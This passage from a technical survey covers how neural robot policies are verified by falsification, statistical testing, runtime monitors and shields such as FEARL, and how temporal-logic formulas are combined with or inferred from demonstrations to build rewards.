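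Even an unlimited verifier would need a description of the inputs to check. Ranges of values can describe every lidar reading with an obstacle straight ahead, but nobody can write the set of all images with a child behind the table as ranges of pixel values. One workaround in the competition uses a generative network to produce the camera images for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The network produces each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The verifier treats the generator and controller as one network with four inputs, so its proof covers the images the generator can produce, which may differ from real camera images.

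### Falsification

Falsification means searching for a violation by running the policy, usually in a simulator. Let M be the simulator, x₀ the starting state and u whatever else the tester can vary over time, such as the wind. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding x₀ and u for which the trajectory M(x₀, u) violates the formula φ. With STL this becomes an optimisation problem:

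minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over x₀ and u.

A run with negative robustness is a counterexample. To keep the search manageable, testers often vary u only at a few evenly spaced times and interpolate between them.

For the robot that brakes only within 2 metres of a wall, the formula is G(distance > 0), so the robustness of a run is the robot's smallest distance from the wall. At 2 m/s, starting 6, 5.5 and 5.1 metres away gives a robustness of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. An optimiser therefore keeps moving the start closer, and at 4.9 metres the robustness is −0.1, which means a collision. If the tester had allowed only a speed of 1 m/s, the search would have found no collision, because the robot always stops in time at that speed.

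Manganaris and colleagues note that the search needs fewer assumptions about the network and its surroundings than a proof does, because it doesn't have to be exhaustive. It also works on systems with a large perception network. One method they describe for self-driving cars alternates between looking for perception errors that would make the controller violate the formula and looking for such errors in the perception network.

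A search can also miss violations that exist. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used simulated annealing, which makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to escape a dead end. The experimenters chose formulas on which this search succeeded 55% to 90% of the time, so 10% to 45% of the searches missed an existing violation. These rates reflect the choice of formulas and are not an estimate for robots in general.

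A search that finds no violation shows only that this search, with this budget and in this simulator, didn't find one. It doesn't give a failure rate, because the optimiser chose the runs, so they aren't a sample of what the robot will meet in use. A counterexample is much stronger evidence, because if it also occurs on the real robot, the policy violates the formula.

### Statistical verification

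Statistical verification uses random sampling instead. The tester draws n test conditions from a fixed distribution, runs the policy once under each, and evaluates the formula on every run. If the policy violates the formula with probability p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

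The 3 is ln 20, about 2.996, rounded up. A policy whose violation rate exceeds the bound would complete the test without a violation less than one time in twenty.

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Tests on real robots tend to be near the top of this table. *HAF-VLA* (2026), for example, reports ten runs per method and task. Showing that a policy fails less than once in 100,000 runs would take 300,000 runs without a failure, or about seven months at one minute each. These rates are also per run, so the risk grows with the number of runs. A policy with a 1% violation rate has a 63% chance of at least one violation in a hundred runs.

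If some runs fail, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the same calculation to any number of failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies it to policies treated as black boxes. The interval is valid at every sample size, but only if the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. A simulator can start afresh for each run, but *Physical AI* warns that hardware trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous session.

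The policy also has to stay fixed. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) draws its test episodes independently of training and of the choice between models. This matters because if a team tests twenty policies that all fail slightly more often than the bound allows, about one will pass by luck on average. Every run also has to end in a pass or fail, so the formula needs a deadline, which rules out tasks such as visiting two offices infinitely often.

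The bound holds only for the distribution of test conditions. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested policies on three household tasks, with the cameras either in their training positions or in new ones. One policy, trained on a mixture of camera views, succeeded in 80 of 90 runs with the cameras in their training positions, which gives a 95% interval of 6% to 19% for its failure rate. With the cameras in new positions, it failed in 42 of 90 runs, or 47%, well above that interval. A method designed for such changes fell less, from 79 successes to 67.

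*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) makes the test part of training. The researchers train with an evolution strategy, which perturbs the network's weights at random and moves them in the directions that score best. They then test the policy on randomly sampled scenarios and add any that cause a violation to the training set. When a test finds no violations, they certify with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to one. Their procedure takes well over 1,000 clean runs, whereas the formula above would require 459 to give the same guarantee for a single fixed policy. They also applied the safety part of the test to 25 published reinforcement-learning policies for simulated walking and hopping robots, and 19 failed. The certificate allows for falls in up to 1% of scenarios, so it is weaker than the paper's claim that its own humanoid policy is guaranteed never to fall, whatever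 the initial state.

### From simulation to a real cart and drone

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, August 2026) used the same kind of test before trials on hardware. The two systems studied were a cart that balances a pole, which has four state variables, and a quadrotor drone, which has twelve. The method also searches for the largest set of starting states from which the policy passes. It begins with an ellipsoid of states in which a classical linear controller is provably stable under a simplified model. Once a neural policy passes there, again with 99% confidence and a 1% violation rate, the algorithm lengthens one axis of the ellipsoid, then trains and tests again. It stops when it can't extend any axis further.

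The final regions had 6.14 times the volume of the initial ellipsoid for the cart and 224.04 times for the drone. Volume ratios grow quickly with the number of dimensions, and both of these correspond to an ellipsoid about 57% longer per axis on average.

Four baselines, all trained with variants of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed every test. On the cart, their violation rates were 2.55% to 13.66% in the initial region and 7.06% to 20.20% in the enlarged one. On the drone, they were 5.26% to 47.62% and 14.95% to 54.05%. But the comparison was uneven because the new method trained on 1,000 processor cores, for 2.5 hours on the cart and 14.3 hours on the drone, while the baselines trained on one core for about 4 and 10 hours.

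Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller with two verified neural policies on the physical machines. One of the neural policies had been trained with sensor and motor noise. With no disturbance, this policy settled the cart in 58 to 85 time steps, whereas the linear controller needed at least 953 of the 1,000 available. On the drone, the linear controller failed in the wind from a powerful fan, and the noise-trained policy followed the course most closely. They ran no neural policy that had failed the statistical test, so these trials cannot show whether passing it predicts success.

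The policies from the first stage of training had passed the test in the initial ellipsoid with no violations. Yet the one trained without noise failed to stabilise the cart, and both drone policies failed to complete the course in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that transfer requires a large verified region. The failures are also a reason for caution about the certificate, because passing without violations in one simulator did not ensure success in a more detailed one.

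### Runtime monitors and shields

A runtime monitor evaluates the formula while the robot is working. For G(distance > 0), it can report a violation only after the robot has hit the wall. Predictive monitors therefore forecast the next few moments with a model of the robot, which engineers either supply or learn from data. Manganaris and colleagues describe monitors that use no formula. Some react to states unlike the training data, and others query a vision-language model for feedback. Researchers have used monitors of this kind on real one-armed and two-armed robots, but these monitors define errors less precisely than a formula does.

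A VLA's confidence in its actions is an unreliable sign of failure. *CalVLA* (2026) explains that a policy can keep assigning high probability to its actions after a missed grasp, because imitating demonstrations doesn't train it to predict whether its attempt will succeed. *CalVLA* retrains the policy on the outcomes of its attempts, so that its action probabilities help to separate failures from successes.

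If a monitor with an explicit formula and accurate measurements raises no alarm, the run has not violated the formula so far. A learned monitor can miss a failure, so the absence of an alarm doesn't justify even that conclusion. With either monitor, a run without an alarm doesn't imply anything about the next run.

A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any that are unsafe, without needing to analyze the network that proposed them. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* uses reachability analysis to build such a shield for diffusion policies. The resulting guarantee applies to every run but depends on the shield's model and sensors. Corsi and colleagues point out that checking every action takes time and that the replacement may be bad for the task. Without further analysis, nobody knows before deployment how often the shield will replace an action.

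### FEARL: verifying the part that chooses the action

FEARL, which Corsi and colleagues published in June 2026, splits the policy into a large controller and a small safety module. The controller compresses the images and the instruction into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The safety module uses this vector and readings from simple sensors, such as lidar distances or the robot's position, to choose the action. The module has two layers of 32 units and is the only part that Corsi and colleagues verify.

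A typical property for indoor navigation is that the module must not choose "forward" if lidar rays 5 to 7, which point ahead, all measure at most 20 centimetres. The property has to hold for every context vector in the allowed range. The proof therefore holds even if the controller misreads the image or hallucinates, regardless of the controller's size. The context has to be bounded because the verifier needs a finite domain to cover.

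The verifier, ε-ProVe, divides the module's inputs into boxes and uses sampled points to decide which boxes are safe. When an input falls in the certified region, the robot executes the module's action directly. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it violates a property. Corsi and colleagues tested FEARL on three simulated tasks: a two-dimensional playground, indoor navigation with a wheeled Stretch robot, and outdoor navigation with a four-legged robot. They ran the indoor task both with a custom controller and with SmolVLA.

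| Task | Certified volume | Verification time | Success without → with shield | Violations without → with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 23 s | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom controller | 78.9% | 25 min | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 45 min | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 55 min | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

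Corsi and colleagues call the loss of performance small. It is at most 2.4 percentage points on three of the four rows, but with SmolVLA, success fell by 11.9 points. The shield replaced about one in ninety of SmolVLA's actions, but an episode can last 500 steps, so it could have replaced five or six actions in one episode. The fall in success is much larger than the 2.7% of violations that the shield prevented, so the shield probably disrupted many runs that would otherwise have reached the goal without a collision.

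They then moved a variant of the indoor policy, without the overhead view, to a physical Stretch robot. The verifier certified 77.1% of the module's inputs, using 100 sample points instead of 3,500. In 18 episodes with the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% and never collided. Without the shield, the success rate was the same, but the robot collided in 27.8% of episodes, or five out of 18. If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would occur in the unshielded episodes only about 2% of the time, so the shield very likely helped. But 18 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

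### What FEARL's certificate covers

The certificate allows for some error. In the simulated tasks, the verifier's target was that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified volume violates a property. The shield is off in that region, so nothing corrects these errors. How often the robot meets them depends on where it spends its time. Corsi and colleagues prove that

violation rate ≤ ρ · d · V,

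where ρ is the 0.5%, V is the certified volume and d is the highest density with which the robot visits any part of the input domain, compared with visiting all parts equally. If the robot spent all its time in one two-hundredth of the indoor domain, d would be at least 200 and the bound no lower than 79%, which is useless. That domain has 23 dimensions with the custom controller, and the lidar readings and contexts that occur in practice may well fill far less of it than that.

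For the same reason, a certified volume of 78.9% does not mean a 78.9% chance of safety. The remaining 21.1% is not necessarily unsafe, because the five indoor properties restrict the robot only when two or three neighbouring rays measure at most 20 centimetres, out of a maximum of 3 metres. That is less than 1% of the domain by volume, so any action would be allowed in most of the uncertified region. This is consistent with how rarely the shield had to replace an action.

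Each property concerns a single decision, so the certificate doesn't cover trajectories. This gap is narrower than for the robot that braked too late, because the simulated Stretch moves at most 6.3 centimetres per decision, well under the 20-centimetre threshold. But a chair leg that only one ray hits doesn't trigger any of the properties. When obstacles are close on both the left and the right, the properties forbid all three available actions, so the shield has no permitted alternative. On the physical robot, a ray with no valid return counted as 3 metres of free space, so neither the module nor the shield would detect an obstacle that doesn't reflect the laser.

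Many requirements can't be stated in terms of these sensors. Corsi and colleagues give the example of not placing a glass near the edge of a table, which requires recognising the glass in an image. They also leave to future work richer temporal requirements, such as "A, then B", and requirements involving several robots. In FEARL, the large controller still has to find the goal, and the certificate doesn't cover this.

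## Building a reward from demonstrations and a given formula

A formula can also be used before there is any policy to check, to help turn demonstrations into a reward. In the methods described here, a person writes the formula, while other methods infer it from the demonstrations too. One method translates an LTL formula into an automaton and runs IRL on the product MDP. Another scores the demonstrations by their STL robustness and builds the reward from the scores.

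### Inverse reinforcement learning on the product MDP

Wen, Papusha and Topcu (2017), in *Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information*, started from an existing method called maximum-likelihood IRL. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a), and assumes that the demonstrator follows a softmax policy:

π(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b).

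As before, Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s. Actions with higher Q(s, a) are more probable, but every action has some probability, so one mistake by the demonstrator does not rule out a reward that otherwise explains the demonstrations well. The algorithm adjusts the weights θ to make the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

Wen and colleagues used the formula in two places, the first of which is the state space. They chose co-safe LTL, in which any run that satisfies a formula does so within finitely many steps. Co-safe tasks include "A, then B" and "avoid obstacles until you reach the goal", but not "keep visiting two offices forever". The algorithm runs each demonstration through the formula's automaton and adds the automaton's state to every recorded state, which provides the memory that ordered tasks need.

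The formula also enters the objective. Let y(s) be the probability that a run from the initial state s satisfies the formula under the current policy. To compute it, the algorithm sets y to 1 in the automaton's accepting states and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly replaces the value of each non-accepting state with the expected value of its successors until the numbers settle. It then chooses θ to minimise

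−log P(demonstrations | θ) − µ Σ y(s),

where the sum runs over all initial states. The constant µ sets how much satisfying the formula counts compared with resembling the demonstrator. The algorithm does not simply add a bonus for satisfying the formula to the reward. It prefers rewards whose softmax policy is likely to satisfy it, which is weaker than requiring a specification-consistent reward.

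The experiment used a ten-by-ten grid. The robot had to visit two green cells in either order and finish at a yellow one without entering a red one. The automaton had six states: four recorded which green cells the robot had visited, and the others were success and failure. Every demonstration started from the same cell and succeeded, and none passed through the upper right of the map. One feature marked the moves that occurred in the demonstrations. The others covered progress at the green cells, arrival at the yellow cell, avoidance of red cells and a penalty for each step.

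Without the formula, IRL gave negative weights to visiting green cells and to avoiding red ones, so the inferred reward slightly favoured driving into red. Wen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. The feature for demonstrated moves already explained the recordings, so the recordings did little to constrain the other weights. Adding the automaton made success far more probable, but the weight on avoiding red stayed small, and the policy did worst in the corner that no demonstration covered.

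With the full objective and µ = 0.01, the weight on avoiding red rose almost to the level of the weight on demonstrated moves. The probability of satisfying the formula averaged 0.999 over the initial states. The lowest value was 0.962, or about one failure in 26 runs from the worst initial state. A softmax policy can't reach a probability of 1 from a cell next to a red one, because it always has some chance of stepping into the red cell.

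Varying µ hardly changed the likelihood of the demonstrations but strongly changed the average probability of success. Many rewards therefore fit the demonstrations about equally well, and the formula determined the choice among them. Ng and Russell described this ambiguity, which here left open whether to avoid red cells or favour them.

Wen and colleagues also left the clause about red cells out of the formula and measured the resulting policy against the full task. It did only slightly worse overall, because the algorithm learned from the demonstrations to avoid red cells, although success was much less likely from some cells close to obstacles. They point out that demonstrations can make up for a missing requirement only if the features can express it and it needs no extra memory. If the clause about one of the green cells had been missing, the automaton would have had no state to record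 that the cell had been visited, and no choice of weights could have compensated.

The method needs the environment's transition probabilities and must recompute Q and y over the whole product during training. This takes little computation for 600 product states, but Wen and colleagues leave large state spaces to future work.

### Scoring demonstrations with signal temporal logic

Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, used neither the transition probabilities nor the product MDP. The user supplies a set Φ of STL requirements and divides them into hard and soft ones. A hard requirement must hold at all times and usually has the form G φ. For example, it may require a joint's speed to stay within its limits. Soft requirements concern performance and may conflict with each other.

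The user also draws a dependency graph, with one node per requirement and an arrow from φ to ψ if φ has to be satisfied before ψ. The graph may not contain cycles. The ancestors of a requirement are all those from which a chain of arrows leads to it, and its weight is

w(φ) = |Φ| − |ancestors(φ)|.

A softmax then turns the weights into positive numbers that sum to 1. In the grid experiments the requirements form a chain:

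- φ₁, hard: always stay at least one cell away from obstacles;
- φ₂, soft: eventually reach the goal (depends on φ₁);
- φ₃, soft: reach it within T_goal steps, the length of the shortest route (depends on φ₁ and φ₂).

The three requirements have 0, 1 and 2 ancestors, so their weights are 3, 2 and 1. Since e³ + e² + e¹ = 20.09 + 7.39 + 2.72 = 30.19, the softmax gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each step up the chain multiplies the weight by e, whatever the requirements are. The user can therefore rank safety above speed but can't set how much more it weighs. A collision with a cushion also gets the same weight as a fall down the stairs.

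Each demonstration d gets a total score, the weighted sum of its robustness values:

r_d = Σ w(φᵢ) ρ(φᵢ, d).

The yellow path on the six-by-six grid is a good demonstration, because it satisfies every requirement. As before, it scores 1 for avoiding red cells, which is now φ₁, and 1 for reaching the goal, now φ₂. Puranic and colleagues write the third requirement as F(t ≤ T_goal), which, read literally, is true of every run, because t is 0 at the start. The evident intention is that the robot should arrive by T_goal, with the time to spare as the score. The yellow path is already as short as possible, so ρ(φ₃) = 0. The total is

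r = 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 = 0.910.

The algorithm then spreads this total over the states of the demonstration, giving state l out of L a reward of (l/L) · r. The yellow path has nine states, so the starting cell gets 0.101, the corner at (0,5) gets 0.506 and the goal gets the full 0.910. The rising factor l/L encourages the robot to move forward along the path, whereas a constant 1/L would give all nine cells the same reward.

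A bad demonstration is one that violates a hard requirement. The green path enters two red cells, so its scores are −1, 1 and 0, and its total is −0.665 + 0.245 = −0.421. The states where the violation happened receive this total, and all others receive zero. Puranic and colleagues reason that the harmless part of a failed attempt may also be part of a good route.

Finally, the algorithm sorts the demonstrations by their totals, multiplies each one's rewards by its rank, adds them up and normalises the result. With these two paths, green has rank 1 and yellow rank 2. Before normalisation, the reward looks like this:

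| Cell | From the yellow path (× 2) | From the green path (× 1) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1), start | 0.202 | 0 | 0.202 |
| (0,5), corner | 1.011 | 0 | 1.011 |
| (4,5), goal | 1.820 | 0 | 1.820 |
| (2,2), red, entered by green | 0 | −0.421 | −0.421 |
| (3,2), red, entered by nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that this table of rewards covers only states that appear in a demonstration. The formula φ₁ applies to every red cell, but at this stage it affects the reward only through the cells that a demonstrator entered.

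The pseudocode counts a demonstration as good only if its hard scores are above zero. The blue path, which passes right beside red cells without entering one, scores exactly zero, so the algorithm would treat it as bad, find no violating state and learn nothing from it.

Puranic and colleagues also state that bad demonstrations get negative rewards, but a weighted sum doesn't ensure this. Suppose all scores lie between −1 and 1, and a demonstration clips an obstacle, scoring −0.2 on that requirement and 1 on the other two. Its weighted total is −0.133 + 0.335 = 0.202, and the rule would assign this positive reward to the states where the collision happened. This doesn't happen in the grids, where entering an obstacle always scores −1, but it could with continuous distances.

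The paper calls the resulting reward non-Markovian because each state's value depends on the score of a whole demonstration. This is a weaker sense than the usual one, because once the table exists, a cell has the same reward however the robot got there.

### From the reward to a policy

The robot trains on this reward by Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state, and after each move it shifts the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate in the new state. In the grid experiments, the robot chose a random action 40% of the time to keep exploring. Training took 3,000 to 10,000 episodes.

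Puranic and colleagues made two changes to the standard procedure. At every step, they evaluate the hard requirements on the run so far and add the scores to the reward. They also end the episode as soon as the run violates a hard requirement or reaches the goal. With these changes, the formula begins to cover cells that no demonstrator entered. For example, if the robot steps into (3,2), the score for φ₁ drops to −1 and the episode ends. Because the added score depends on the robot's own history, the reward is non-Markovian in the usual sense during training.

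The changes also allow training on a new map of the same size, starting from the old reward. On FrozenLake, a standard test in which a character must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, the robot used five demonstrations from one map to learn routes on three others with holes in different places.

Puranic and colleagues say that the added score behaves like potential shaping and so preserves the optimal policies. But potential shaping adds a difference between the values of two states, whereas their pseudocode adds the score itself at every step. The known result about potential shaping doesn't cover that case, so showing whether maximising the reward leads to satisfying the formula requires a separate argument.

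For tasks with several goals, the algorithm trains a separate policy for each leg of the route and joins them. It does this for all k! orders of the k goals and keeps the joined route with the best score on the soft requirements. If the user prescribes an order, it only needs to try that one. For the task "A, then B", a robot would follow one policy until it reached A and another from there to B. The robot still needs memory, but the switch between policies now provides it instead of an automaton state.

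### Three demonstrations against seventy

Puranic and colleagues compared their method with maximum causal entropy IRL, a standard algorithm that finds the most random policy that matches the demonstrator's average behaviour, and a reward that explains it. Besides grids and FrozenLake, they used Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill.

| Environment | Demonstrations, entropy IRL | Demonstrations, STL method | Time, entropy IRL | Time, STL method |
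|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | 70 | 3 | 3.8 s | 2.6 s |
| 7 × 7 grid | 150 | 5 | 6.8 s | 2.7 s |
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 | 150 | 4 | 4.0 s | 2.8 s |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 | 800 | 5 | 13.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Mountain Car | 10–20 | 2–3 | over 60 s | 3.0 s |

The demonstration counts for entropy IRL are approximate. For the 5 × 5 grid, the paper's text gives a minimum of 60, but an appendix shows a reward recovered from "over 40". The demonstrations for entropy IRL were all optimal, whereas those for the STL method included bad and suboptimal ones. Puranic and colleagues compared the rewards with a known correct one and found theirs more accurate on the grid. On Mountain Car, the two methods recovered very similar rewards. When the task had two goals to visit, entropy IRL failed to recover a usable reward even from 300 demonstrations.

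Only the STL method had the formula, so these numbers do not compare two ways of learning from the same information. The STL method is told which cells are dangerous and which cell is the goal, while entropy IRL has to infer both from the routes alone. The STL method also gets the length of the shortest route, because Puranic and colleagues compute T_goal with a breadth-first search of the map. The formula also makes the failed demonstration useful to the STL method by marking it as a failure and identifying the step where it failed. Entropy IRL would have to treat the collision as something the demonstrator wanted.

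Puranic's dissertation attributes the advantage over earlier methods to "additional information in the form of formally-specified task objectives". The table therefore shows roughly how many optimal demonstrations a few lines of STL can replace on small grids. This is useful because someone who knows STL can write three formulas in less time than it takes to record 800 routes.

A fairer test of the scoring rules would be to give the same formulas to an IRL method, such as that of Wen and colleagues, or to train on the formulas without demonstrations. The closest comparison in the paper is with ordinary Q-learning, which used hand-written rewards and no demonstrations. On FrozenLake, the STL method needed less exploration per episode. On Mountain Car, its results varied more, but its worst average was better than the best average of ordinary Q-learning. This is some evidence that the demonstrations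 and the formula together reduce the exploration needed, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Learning the priorities as well

A table of rewards works only when states repeat, and a robot that measures distances with a laser almost never gets the same readings twice. In a follow-up, *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) extended the method to continuous states and random outcomes. They fitted a neural network to the rewards at the demonstrated states and used it to estimate rewards for the states in between.

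Drawing the dependency graph by hand was another obstacle, because it becomes impractical with many requirements. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, introduced PeGLearn, an algorithm that derives the graph from the robustness scores. For each demonstration, it draws an arrow from one requirement to another if the first scored higher by more than a small threshold. It then averages the arrows over all demonstrations and cancels those that point in opposite directions. The resulting graph orders the requirements by average score, and the weight formula is unchanged.

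The order reflects priorities only if people perform best on what matters most to them. Puranic and colleagues assume that the demonstrators' performance reflects their intentions, but it may not. A speed limit that the robot can hardly exceed will score well in every demonstration, whether or not the demonstrators care about it. If half of the demonstrators hit something, the average score for avoiding obstacles falls, and the weight given to that requirement may fall too.

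In a user study of the orderings, 146 people watched videos from a driving simulator and ranked three requirements: keeping to the lane centre, respecting speed limits and keeping a safe distance. PeGLearn's rankings differed from theirs in 47.5% of positions on average, compared with 66.0% for random rankings and 72.4% for a method based on clustering.

Puranic and colleagues also simulated the MiR100, an industrial mobile robot, placing the robot, the goal and three obstacles at random in every episode. They used 30 demonstrations, recorded from a robot at different stages of its training on a reward designed by experts. Of these, 15 ended in a collision or ran out of time. Over 100 trials, a policy trained on the inferred reward with the PPO algorithm reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 81% for one trained on the expert reward. With another algorithm, D4PG, the success rates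 were 90% and 93%. The experiment shows that the method can nearly match an expert reward using demonstrations of mixed quality, but it did not test the method with human demonstrators.

### Simulated arms, doors and drawers

In all of these methods the reward is fixed once the algorithm has processed the demonstrations, so a robot given mediocre demonstrations trains on a mediocre reward. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) puts reward inference and training in a loop. The best runs so far are kept in a set called the frontier, which initially contains the demonstrations. PeGLearn infers a reward from the frontier, the robot trains on it, and the trained policy produces new runs. If the new runs are better, they enter the frontier and the cycle repeats.

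"Better" here refers to a number called the performance-graph advantage:

PGA = (sum of the robustness scores) − λ · (sum of the differences between every pair of scores).

The constant λ is at least 0 and less than 1. The second term penalises runs that do very well on one requirement and barely meet another. For example, runs with scores (3, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 1) both sum to 4, but their pairwise differences sum to 6 and 2. With λ = 0.5 their advantages are 1 and 3, so the more even run ranks higher.

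The penalty can also rank a worse run above a better one. A run with scores (−1, 2, −1) satisfies one of the three requirements and has an advantage of 0 − 6λ. A run with scores (−1, −1, −1) satisfies none and has an advantage of −3, so it ranks higher if λ is above 0.5. Puranic and colleagues use these two runs to explain why the differences alone would be a poor objective, but including the sum fixes the problem only when λ is below 0.5.

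Puranic and colleagues prove that the average advantage of the frontier rises with every update, because the update admits only runs above the old average and discards those below it. They assume that the requirements describe the task accurately, that at least one demonstration satisfies all of them, and that the robot never stops exploring. The proof applies to the stored runs and doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach the maximum. They mention conflicting requirements as one reason it might not.

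Every experiment used five demonstrations, again generated by trained policies. The published version of *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* added two tasks in which the robot also has to avoid hazards.

| Simulated task | Success in tests | Demonstrations used by other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target pose | over 99% | 50 |
| Moving a surgical robot to a needle | over 99% | 100 |
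| Placing a cube | 96% | 4 to 100 |
| Opening a door | 100% | 4 to 100 |
| Driving to a goal past hazards | 98% | about 25 |
| Closing a drawer with a mobile arm | 100% | no count given |

The requirements for the cube task are only that the cube end up at the target and do so in time. They don't include gripping or lifting. The robot learned to pick up the cube when the target was in the air and to push it when the target was on the table. Four of the five demonstrations for this task had succeeded, as had three of the five for the door task.

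The comparison with other methods is less one-sided here than on the grids. OPIRL, an IRL method, solved both the cube and door tasks with 4 to 16 demonstrations, a range that includes five. On the door, its training was much less stable with 4 than with 16, and it stored 100 times as many steps in memory. The other methods did not have the STL requirements, so the objection about unequal information applies to these results too.

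In the two tasks with hazards, the user also required the robot to avoid the hazards at all times, which the success rate does not measure. The robot reached its goal in 98% of the driving tests, but Puranic and colleagues also report a mean cost of 28%, and cost arises only when the robot gets too close to a hazard. For the drawer task, the mean cost was 19%. Policies trained on expert-designed rewards had similar costs.

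### Why combine demonstrations with a formula

One argument for this approach is that it can use failed demonstrations. Behaviour cloning copies any collision in the recording, and IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator acted nearly optimally. A formula separates good attempts from bad ones, so nobody has to label them. This helps because people who can write down what a robot should do are often clumsy at steering one. The experiments support the argument fairly well, since a mix of good and bad demonstrations was enough in most of them, but the later methods still require one fully successful demonstration.

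The method also needs few demonstrations, which helps because people's time is expensive, but the robot needs a lot of practice instead. Training on the cube took ten million simulated steps. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would need more than eleven days of continuous practice. The saving is therefore greatest where a good simulator exists, and a team without one may prefer to record another fifty demonstrations.

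Finally, engineers can trace the reward back to its sources. If the robot on the six-by-six grid avoids (2,2), they can see that the cell's reward of −0.421 comes from one demonstration, which scored −1 on φ₁ at a weight of 0.665 and 1 on φ₂ at a weight of 0.245. If the robot behaves oddly, they can correct the requirement, its place in the graph or the demonstration, and recompute the reward. Ordinary IRL with hand-chosen features also allows some of this. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, the negative weight on avoiding red cells was easy to see. In continuous tasks, however, the trace is exact only at the demonstrated states, because a neural network interpolates the reward everywhere else.

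## Inferring the formula itself from demonstrations

The reward-building methods of Wen, Puranic and their colleagues start from a handwritten formula. Many people who can demonstrate a task can't write temporal logic, and those who can may leave out a rule they follow without thinking. Specification inference instead tries to recover the formula from the demonstrations. Engineers can then use the inferred formula to build a reward, plan, or check a policy.

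### Why a formula and not a reward

IRL already infers the purpose of a demonstration, as a numerical reward function. *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) repeats the criticisms that people find a reward function hard to understand and correct, and that it can't represent goals with a complicated order in time. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) adds two practical problems. Its example is a robot on a grid that must reach a yellow charging tile without touching a red lava tile. If the robot steps on a blue water tile, it must also dry off on a brown tile before it charges.

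If the rule about drying comes from a second set of demonstrations, the robot has to combine it with what it has already learned. The behaviour that results from adding two rewards depends heavily on their scales and on the discount factor. Two formulas can simply be joined with "and", although someone still has to check that at least one run satisfies both.

A learned reward can also fail when the surroundings change. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used IRL to learn a reward for the charging task without the water tiles. With a discount factor of 0.69, the best route under this reward avoided the lava. When they removed one charging tile and kept the same reward, the best route went through lava. At that discount, a charger four steps further away is worth less than a quarter as much. A long safe detour can therefore score less than a short lava crossing, even with the lava penalty included,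 whereas the formula G ¬lava rules out any crossing.

A trajectory either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a formula can't directly express "run as fast as possible", although Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that "win the race" often leads to the same behaviour. Most methods also need someone to supply the propositions, such as one that is true when a sensor detects lava.

### Every demonstration satisfies "true"

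Suppose that a robot can move freely between three rooms, A, B and C, or stay where it is. The demonstrator wants it to visit A and then B. Three recordings, each listing the robot's room at three successive moments, are A C B, C A B and A B C. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible runs of this length. Here are three candidate formulas:

| Candidate | Formula | Recordings that satisfy it | Possible runs that satisfy it |
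|---|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | true | 3 of 3 | 27 |
| A, then B | (¬B U A) ∧ F B | 3 of 3 | 6 |
| A, then B, and C at some point | (¬B U A) ∧ F B ∧ F C | 3 of 3 | 3 |

The demonstrations fit all three candidate formulas equally well, but "true" is useless because every behavior satisfies it, and the last candidate turns a coincidence into a requirement. Inferring rewards involves the same ambiguity, since a reward of zero everywhere also fits any demonstration.

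If the demonstrator labelled B A C as a failure, the learner could rule out the formula "true". But Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, point out that asking for failures can be unsafe in robotics, because somebody would have to spill the drink or hit the obstacle. Without failures, the learner needs another reason to prefer one formula over the others. It can't rely on length alone, because the shortest formula is "true".

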